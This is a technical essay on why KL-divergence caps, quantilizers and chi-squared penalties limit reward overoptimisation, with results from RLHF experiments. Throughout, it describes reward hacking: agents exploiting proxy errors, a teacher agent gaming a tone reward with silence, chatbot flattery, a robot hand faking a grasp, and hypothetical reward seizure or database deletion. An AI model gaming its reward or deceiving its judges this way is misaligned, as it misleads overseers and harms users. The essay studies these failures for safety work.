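Suppose human utility always lies between 0 and 1. An agent that moves a total probability of T from some outcomes to others can lower expected utility by at most T. This T is the total variation distance between p and q. Pinsker's inequality limits it, with D in nats:

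T ≤ √(D/2).

To prove this, we merge the outcomes into two groups, those that the agent makes more likely and the rest. Let b be the first group's default probability and let a be the probability the agent achieves for it, so a − b = T. Merging can't increase the divergence, so D is at least the divergence between the two groups' probabilities. As a function of a, that divergence has a second derivative of 1/(a(1 − a)), which is never below 4, while 2(a − b)² has a second derivative of 4. Both functions are zero and have zero slope at a = b, so the two-group divergence is at least 2(a − b)², and D is therefore at least 2T².

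The loss in expected utility is therefore at most √(D/2) times the difference between the best and worst utilities. At 0.1 bits the bound is 19 per cent of this range, and at 1 bit it is 59 per cent. From 2 nats (2.9 bits) upwards, the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss. To guarantee a loss below 1 per cent of the range, we would have to keep the divergence below 0.0003 bits.

The bound is even less useful when the worst outcome is much worse than the others. If ordinary outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1 and a disaster has utility −1000, the bound guarantees a loss of less than 1 only if KL divergence is capped at about two millionths of a nat.

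If we know the default distribution p, we can get a sharper bound, because the largest possible loss for a given divergence comes from tilting p by −u. In the earlier world that people had arranged to suit themselves, where expected utility was 0.9, an agent limited to 0.1 bits of divergence can lower it by at most 0.13, compared with Pinsker's bound of 0.19. The sharper bound depends on the default probabilities of bad outcomes, so a KL cap might seem to protect us well if those probabilities were tiny.

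### Rare disasters

Suppose a disaster has a default probability of one in a million, and an agent's proxy scores it far above everything else. If the agent raises its probability to a and leaves the relative probabilities of the other outcomes unchanged, the cost is

D(q‖p) ≈ a · log₂(a/10⁻⁶) + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a).

At a = 0.55, the KL divergence is 0.55 × 19.07 − 0.45 × 1.15 = 9.97 bits. An agent limited to 10 bits can therefore make the disaster more likely than not. Raising its probability to 1 per cent, ten thousand times the default, takes only 0.12 bits.

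These divergences are small because KL divergence is an average of log(q/p). At a probability of 55 per cent, the disaster is 550,000 times as likely as before, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 19 bits, and averaging over q roughly halves it. A finite cap of any size completely rules out only those outcomes whose default probability is zero.

### Quantilizers

The agent can use 10 bits much more safely by sampling from the best 1/1024 of the default distribution, ranked by its proxy, and keeping the relative probabilities within that share unchanged. No outcome becomes more than 1024 times as likely as before, so the probability of the disaster can't exceed about 0.1 per cent, even if the disaster has the highest proxy score.

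An agent that chooses in this way is a quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI announced the design in *New paper* (2015), which illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings even if that causes a crash.

Suppose human utility is u = g − c, where c is a cost that the proxy leaves out and is never negative. A quantilizer that samples from the best 1/n of the default has q(x) ≤ n·p(x) for every outcome, so

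E_q[u] ≥ E_q[g] − n · E_p[c].

The designer needs to know only that the default's expected harm is low, not which outcomes are harmful. A quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy score possible under its cap on q/p, because it makes the highest-scoring outcomes as likely as the cap allows before giving any probability to others.

In the earlier example of an agent with a job to do, the agent's default behaviour leaves the job undone half of the time and ends in disaster 0.1 per cent of the time. Expected human utility is 0.49. Tilting this default with 1 bit of KL divergence raises the probability of disaster to 5.6 per cent and lowers expected utility to 0.36. A quantilizer that samples from the best half also uses 1 bit, but its probability of disaster is only 0.2 per cent and it raises expected utility to 0.98.

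Stronger quantilizers do worse, and expected utility falls below the default at n ≈ 46, or 5.5 bits. At 10 bits the quantilizer always causes the disaster, because the best 1/1024 of this default contains only the disaster. The cap on q/p protects people only if n times the default probability of disaster is small. *When to use quantilization* defends a related assumption that human teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function, but should remember to include mistakes they often make themselves.

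A quantilizer is also bad at finding rare good outcomes. If a cure for a disease has a default probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with n = 1024 will find it at most 0.1 per cent of the time, whereas an agent with a 10-bit KL cap could find it 55 per cent of the time.

The caps multiply over a series of decisions. If an agent makes ten choices, each from the best 1/1024 of its options, some sequences could become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as before. To keep the overall cap at 1024, the agent would have to choose from the best half each time.

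### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between limiting the largest ratio and averaging its logarithm. It averages the ratio itself:

χ²(q‖p) = E_q[q/p] − 1.

A quantilizer that samples from the best 1/n has a chi-squared divergence of n − 1. We can therefore compare three limits, each set just high enough to allow a given quantilizer. The table shows the highest probability an agent could give the one-in-a-million disaster under each limit.

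| Quantilizer | Cap on q/p | Cap on chi-squared | Cap on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1/2 (1 bit) | 0.0002% | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| Best 1/32 (5 bits) | 0.003% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Best 1/1024 (10 bits) | 0.1% | 3.2% | 55% |
| Best 1/32,768 (15 bits) | 3.3% | 18% | 79% |

Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum level of human utility. Let ρ be the correlation between u and g under the default, which must be positive, and let σ_u and σ_g be their standard deviations. Then

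(E_q[u] − E_p[u])/σ_u ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (E_q[g] − E_p[g])/σ_g − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ].

The reason is that, in units of standard deviations, the proxy equals ρ times human utility plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder uncorrelated with human utility. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an agent can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. If the proxy's average rises by more than the remainder can account for, average human utility must have risen too.

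In our example, the quantilizer that samples from the best half has χ² = 1, and the correlation is 0.78. The formula guarantees an expected utility of at least 0.77, and the actual value is 0.98. For the tilt that also uses 1 bit, χ² is 3.8 and the right-hand side is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement, and that agent is in fact worse than the default.

The guarantee requires an estimate of ρ, which developers could get by rating a sample of default behaviour. But if disasters are too rare to appear in the sample, the estimate will be too high. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that it may be impossible to make the right-hand side positive, in which case an agent that maximises it will at best match the default.

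When an agent acts over many steps, it also matters which distributions we compare. RLHF penalises changes in the probabilities of actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to that policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state, or takes each action in each state. They prove that, in general, almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a minimum true reward.

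They tested these penalties in five environments. The table gives median true rewards over five runs. The last two columns cover penalties on how often the agent takes each action in each state. A chatbot's answer counts as a single action, so the two KL penalties are the same for the chatbot.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, action probabilities | KL, state–action visits | Chi-squared, state–action visits |
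|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

In the glucose simulation, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing visits instead of action probabilities. In the pandemic simulation, that change produced about half of the improvement, and switching from KL to chi-squared produced the other half. The switch to chi-squared mattered most in the grid. Penalising only how often the agent visits each state gave better results in the pandemic simulation but worse results in traffic. For the chatbot, the gain of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty, though the chi-squared runs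 varied less. The table reports each method at its best penalty strength, which developers couldn't identify without knowing the true reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors

So far we have assumed that utilities are bounded, or at least have a finite spread. Kwa and colleagues drop this assumption and let the proxy be wrong by any amount. They write the proxy as human utility plus an error, g = u + e. Their results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of x. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while financial returns are heavy-tailed.

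Take the good case first, where u and e are independent by default and both have light tails. The tilt factorises:

exp(k·g) = exp(k·u) · exp(k·e).

Tilting by the proxy therefore tilts utility and error separately, and expected human utility is the same as if the agent had tilted by u itself with the same k. The bits spent on u are the aligned component and those spent on the error are the orthogonal component. If u has no upper limit, expected utility rises without limit as the penalty relaxes, which is what Kwa and colleagues' theorem states. (The tilt must exist for every k. It does for normal distributions, but for exponential ones it stops existing at some finite k.)

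With a heavy-tailed error, the sum Z in the tilt is infinite for every positive k. An agent can then obtain an enormous expected proxy score at almost no cost in KL divergence. Suppose the default probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which gives an average score of 1.5. Scores above a million have a default probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and average 1.5 million. If the agent raises their probability to one in ten thousand, the average score increases by 150, and the cost is

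10⁻⁴ · log₂(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.005 bits.

The agent could get the same gain with as few bits as we like by aiming for even higher scores even more rarely. If the scores had an exponential distribution with the same mean, this gain would require 138 bits.

The agent behaves as before in all but one case in ten thousand, so if human utility u lies between 0 and 1, its expected value changes by at most 0.0001. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if u is light-tailed, its expected value approaches the default as the divergence approaches zero. They call unlimited proxy reward with no gain in human utility "catastrophic Goodhart". The name suggests a worse outcome than the theorem shows, since people end up as well off as under the default.

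The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over texts can be produced by choosing tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time.

Training might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow, and human utility may grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap. In their informal model, an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward and how extreme those exploits are. Once exploits account for most of the reward, the AI gains more by making them more extreme and reducing ordinary quality than by making them less frequent.

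A bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward has upper and lower limits has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Capping the chi-squared divergence would help if the proxy has a finite standard deviation, because the average score could then rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. In the example above, a gain of 150 would require a chi-squared divergence of at least 30,000.

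### When errors depend on utility

The good case requires the error to be independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues show that light tails and an error that averages zero at every level of utility aren't enough. In their counterexample, utility u has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when u is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then nearly always come from large errors on outcomes in that range. Under strong selection, expected utility tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because an outcome with u close to 1 needs the smallest error to reach a high score. Either way, expected utility stops rising, whereas with an independent light-tailed error it would rise without limit.

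In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors accompany low values of the goal. If the probability of an error above m falls as 1/m^(b−1), then the average value of the goal among candidates with proxy scores above m falls at the same rate. Doubling the cutoff divides this average by 4 when b = 3 and by 16 when b = 5. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a lighter tail (larger b) makes the harm worse, but doubling the cutoff also takes more bits of selection when the tail is lighter. Each additional bit halves the average for every b, so the harm per bit is the same.

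To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also used an optimisation algorithm to search for texts with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, but the text is so improbable that this would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

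This is good but indirect evidence that these two models don't allow catastrophic Goodhart at a low KL divergence. The tests measured the distribution of the whole proxy score, not of its error, and no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. The tests also couldn't show whether errors are independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors aren't independent, because language models can overoptimise their rewards even though the tails appear light. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

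### A default learned by imitation

All these guarantees concern the distance from p, but p may not be the behaviour that people trust. A language model's default behaviour, for example, imitates human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to an imitation doesn't ensure staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose trusted people never take some action, and a model of them takes it one time in a thousand. The KL divergence of the people from the model is 0.0014 bits, so the model is a good imitation by the usual standard. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

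Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any such hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts that people will maximise the agent's proxy. If adding this switch to the program takes L bits, the new hypothesis has at least 2^−L times the prior probability of the original. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the imitator can't rule out the switch. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise its proxy, adding about L bits in total to its KL divergence from the imitator.

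More data helps very little. Once an event has happened, the agent may need a more complex one as its signal, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

If L is 20, the imitator makes the switch with a probability of about one in a million, as in the earlier disaster example. An agent with a 10-bit KL cap could make the switch about 55 per cent of the time, while a quantilizer with n = 1024 would do so at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

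No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the agent's default. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) for each 256-token conversation.

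With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent learned to stay silent only some of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the default to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent. Silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

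The experiment shows that an agent can push an imitation into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't show that seizing control of a reward, the outcome that most worries Cohen and colleagues, would require an equally small divergence. Silence is an especially simple strategy, and the damage was minor.

They also warn against capping total variation distance instead. An agent limited this way would increase the probability only of actions that are optimal for its proxy, even if the default were the trusted policy itself. A cap of 0.01 would allow a 1 per cent probability of disaster, even if disaster were impossible under the default.

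The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. Such requests become rare over time. If the true model is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the people, so capping its divergence from the imitator also caps its divergence from the people.

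Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator. An imitator also wouldn't prevent disasters that trusted people cause very rarely, since an agent with a 10-bit cap could still make a one-in-a-million accident more likely than not.

### Spending the budget in the wrong direction

Even with a safe default and a low KL limit, an agent can do harm if its proxy combines people's preferences badly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study what happens when developers fit a single reward model to the choices of people who disagree. They define distortion as the highest average utility possible within a KL limit, divided by the average utility that the trained model achieves.

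Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. When comparing answers x and y, a person chooses x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s·(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is the person's utility and s measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. They prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with s.

The proof uses three answers. For a numerical example, we set s to 10 and suppose that one user in 5000 belongs to a minority.

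| Answer | Utility for the majority | Utility for the minority | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

Suppose nearly all comparisons that involve A or B are against C. B wins slightly more of these than A, because the minority strongly prefers B to C, while most people prefer C to both. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A is 500 times as good on average.

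C has the highest reward, but the default almost never produces it, and the agent can't make it likely within a limit of 1 bit. The default splits nearly all its probability equally between A and B, for an average utility of 0.05. With 1 bit, the agent can make either A or B almost certain. It chooses B, which lowers average utility to 0.0002. Choosing A would have raised it to 0.1.

This example depends on the comparisons mostly involving C while the default hardly ever produces it. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can be roughly as large as s when developers collect comparisons from the default itself, but they don't know whether it can still grow exponentially.

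They also study Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a single reward. Instead, it looks for a distribution within the KL cap that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other distribution within the cap. Its distortion is never more than

(s/2) · (1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s),

which is about 5 when s is 10. No method can guarantee less if each person makes only one comparison. In our example, Nash learning would choose A, since people prefer it to B about 73 per cent of the time. The proof requires only that the allowed distributions form a closed convex set, so the guarantee also holds for a chi-squared cap.

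Distortion is a ratio of utilities, so it depends on where we set zero utility. It also compares the trained model with the best model possible within the KL limit, rather than with the default model. If Nash learning guarantees a fifth of the best possible average utility and the default model achieves half of it, the training could leave people worse off.

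## Overoptimisation measured in language models

The theorems about KL limits don't give the divergence at which a real reward model stops being a useful guide. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, because they would have to judge many answers at many levels of optimisation. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge instead. Most later measurements extend or test their results.

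### The gold-model experiment

The gold model, which stood in for human judgement, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Gao and colleagues used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the gold model. This gold score takes the place of human utility u.

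They scaled the gold score to average 0 by default, with a standard deviation of 1. Writing d for the square root of D(q‖p), they fitted one curve for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial slope and β determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh its benefits. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using data up to n = 1000 (about 6 nats), then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

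The early part of the best-of-n curve fits the earlier approximation for weak optimisation, in which expected utility rises by ρ·√(2D) standard deviations, and so linearly in d.

Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where it equals α²/(4β), and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Further along the curves, the best-of-n score returns to its default value at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning score does so at about 7.4 times.

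The following table uses made-up values for a best-of-n curve, α = 0.6 and β = 0.15. To estimate the aligned component, we treat the gold score as human utility and assume it is normally distributed by default. A gain of R standard deviations then requires at least R²/2 nats.

| D(q‖p) | n | Gold score | Aligned component | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6 | 0.45 | 0.10 nats | 10% |
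| 4 nats | 150 | 0.60 | 0.18 nats | 4.5% |
| 9 nats | 22,000 | 0.45 | 0.10 nats | 1.1% |
| 16 nats | 24 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The aligned share of the divergence starts at 18 per cent and falls to a quarter of that by the peak. Under the same assumption, it falls to a quarter of its starting value for any α and β. Returning to the baseline would take 24 million draws, so someone using best-of-n with this proxy would probably pass the peak without doing worse than the baseline.

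### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can be optimised further before the gold score starts to fall. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles the highest gold score and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs.

More training data also helped, although α and β didn't follow a clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

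The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Developers can also replace the proxy during training by collecting new comparisons from the partly trained model. If α and β stay constant and the rounds' distances add up to d, dividing the training into m equal rounds raises the final gold score by β·d·log m. Gao and colleagues didn't test this extrapolation from the fitted curve. The formula must fail for large m, since each round would then be too short for the curve to apply.

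### Comparing KL divergence across methods

Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach a given gold score and to overoptimise. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as log n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the result of the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Some changes to a language model raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a small, well-chosen change can greatly alter the model's behaviour and add little divergence. The orthogonal component includes changes of the first kind, as well as changes that raise the proxy score but leave the average gold score unchanged. No distribution has a higher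 expected proxy score than the exponential tilt at the same divergence, so if a method needs much more KL than the tilt to reach the same proxy score, the excess must come from something other than raising that score.

A KL cap that works for one method can therefore be wrong for another. A cap set at the peak of a best-of-n curve might stop reinforcement learning while it was still improving the answers. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, but reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's early gains in the gold score, and later reached a higher peak.

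Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty itself. In those tests, the gold score depended only on the model's KL divergence from the default. A penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, and at any given divergence it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert states instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, but he gives no experiment to support this. Gao and colleagues tested their claim experimentally, but they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

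### How much optimisation the data supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing scaling law for training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, then tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score over all values of n rose linearly with √(log M).

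For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so ten proxies of this size were too few to show which formula was better. The formula with the square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

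They derive the formula from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. An agent can therefore do no better than to pick the best of those answers that are relevant to the prompt. If a share s of all answers is relevant, then

gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ D, log(1 + 2sM) } ).

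With s = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a 37 per cent increase for 500 times as much data. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(sM), which adds about one bit each time the data doubles.

The model leaves out generalisation, which is most of what a reward model is for. In the model, comparing two answers gives no information about a third, but the real proxies had to score answers to prompts they had never seen. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the formula than for this explanation of why it holds.

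Aouad and colleagues got nearly the same results from exponential tilting as from best-of-n. But both methods reweighted the same sampled answers, and nobody trained a language model against the proxies. The experiment therefore doesn't test the reinforcement learning curve or explain why reinforcement learning uses so much more KL.

### Best-of-n with many samples

In mathematics, researchers can replace the gold model with a check of whether the answer is correct. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used such checks to study how large n can safely be.

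Huang and colleagues start from the proxy's mean squared error on default answers, ε². Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so the proxy's mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most n·ε², and the average size of its error is at most √n·ε. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.2 at n = 4 and 1, the full width of the scale, at n = 100. They prove that in some cases the loss grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

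If n is small, the sample may not contain a good answer. The number of draws needed depends on coverage, which is how well the default represents the good answers. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C, the average of q*/p under a target distribution q*, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. A higher C means that good answers are rarer by default. They prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below √(C·ε²)/4, which is 0.1 when C = 16 and ε = 0.1. Best-of-n can fall further short than this even with the ideal n, because n controls both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the proxy.

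Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that penalises chi-squared divergence and uses samples only to approximate the resulting distribution. Extra samples improve the approximation without increasing the optimisation pressure. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, chi-squared |
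|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and MATH contains harder ones. Best-of-n fell below the base model only with the weakest reward model, on GSM8K and on a set of mathematics and chemistry questions, where the drop was barely larger than the margin of error. With the stronger reward models, best-of-n was still much better than the base model at 8,192 samples, although a smaller n might have done better. Many of the differences between best-of-n and the chi-squared method were within the margin of error, and the chi-squared results use the best penalty strength for each task.

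These results support the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, but the fall isn't always steep enough to matter at practical values of n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K with several reward models.

### Can there be more than one turning point?

If human utility can change direction only once as optimisation increases, developers who have found a peak know that stronger optimisation will only reduce it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim to prove this for best-of-n and exponential tilting. According to their theorem, true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak in the rise-then-fall case the hacking threshold.

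The theorem is too strong as they state it, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers in the bottom half by proxy score are useless, and those from there up to the top 1 per cent are good. The top 1 per cent are useless again, except for the top 0.01 per cent, which are good. If a good answer is worth 1 and a useless one 0, the expected value of best-of-n is

0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

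This changes direction twice, rising from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.92 at n = 5, falling to 0.06 at n = 500 and rising again to 0.63 at n = 10,000. The conclusion does hold if average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

That condition may often be reasonable, but developers would have to check it at proxy scores that the default model rarely reaches. The method Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the threshold also needs a sample of answers whose true rewards are known. If the sample contains no answers from the extreme tail, the method can't detect a turning point that depends on them.

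### Training without the KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the usual KL penalty with a reward for randomness. Since the entropy of a distribution is a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, this amounts to choosing a different default. The reward pulls the model towards random text instead of towards the original model's writing. (They also divided the reward by the length of the text, to stop the model from collecting more of it by writing longer answers.)

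The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to write summaries, and GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models quickly overoptimised however large the reward for randomness was, whereas training with an ordinary KL penalty worked well. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised, even when the rate was halved.

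Slow training was enough to keep the smallest model stable, since the model did about as well without the reward for randomness. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, because in both cases the model moves less far from where it started.

The differences between model sizes are harder to reconcile with the early results. Gao and colleagues found that two models of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the KL budget a model can use varies with its size. They ran each configuration only once, so the middle-sized model may have done worst by chance.

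Some KL terms penalise divergence from the recent version of the model that generated the training data, rather than from the original model. They keep individual updates small but don't limit how far the model can drift over the whole of training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, collapsed without a term of this kind when models were trained from scratch with sparse rewards. That collapse isn't evidence that a penalty towards the original model prevents overoptimisation.

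### A gold model is not human utility

Gao and colleagues print sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 draws is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 describes a tornado and has a high proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 describes a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score is 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

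One riddle doesn't show how often the gold model is wrong, but there is other evidence that such models disagree with people fairly often. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) was 75.2 per cent accurate on held-out preference data. Some of the remaining quarter is probably due to people disagreeing with each other rather than to model errors.

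The experiments measure only the errors that a proxy adds to those of the gold model. If the gold model and its proxies share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores and the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that human labels also differ from what people want. In their example, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because that convinced the people judging it.

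Flattery by chatbots is a likely example of overoptimisation. Lambert describes how GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, praised a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. He suggests that preference data can encourage flattery if it gives too much weight to being supportive. A gold model trained on the same kind of data could also reward flattery.

Lambert also describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that needs no gold model. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The comparison detects errors specific to one half of the data, but not preferences that both halves share. Human utility could therefore peak earlier than either kind of experiment suggests.

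### Divergence in text and divergence in consequences

All these experiments measure how far the distribution over texts has moved. People mostly care about the text's effects, especially when a language model writes code or controls software. Critics argue that KL penalties keep sentences fluent but do little to limit the plans those sentences describe.

Taken literally, the criticism conflicts with the data processing inequality. If a text would have the same effects whichever version of the model wrote it, the divergence over consequences can't exceed the divergence over texts, so capping the total divergence of the text also caps the divergence of its consequences.

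The critics are right that this cap can be very loose. Suppose a coding agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of deciding to delete a database, and training raises that to 50 per cent. By the chain rule, the change in that decision adds about 4 bits to the KL divergence from the original model, and the rest of the text adds nothing if the agent writes it exactly as the original model would have after the same decision. Over 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.004 bits per token.

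Harmless changes can increase the KL divergence far more. If the original model is equally likely to use either of two spellings at 200 places in a text, always choosing the same one adds 200 bits. Gibberish also adds many bits, about 13 for each token that the original model gives a probability of one in 10,000. A KL penalty is therefore very effective at preventing nonsense but much less effective at preventing a rare but fluent plan.

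A more optimistic argument is that many recent training algorithms limit how much each update can change the probabilities of actions. Models trained this way should mostly become more likely to do things that have already worked, and should seldom come up with bizarre solutions. For example, an AI that has to get someone out of a burning building wouldn't blow up the building unless similar actions had earned rewards before.

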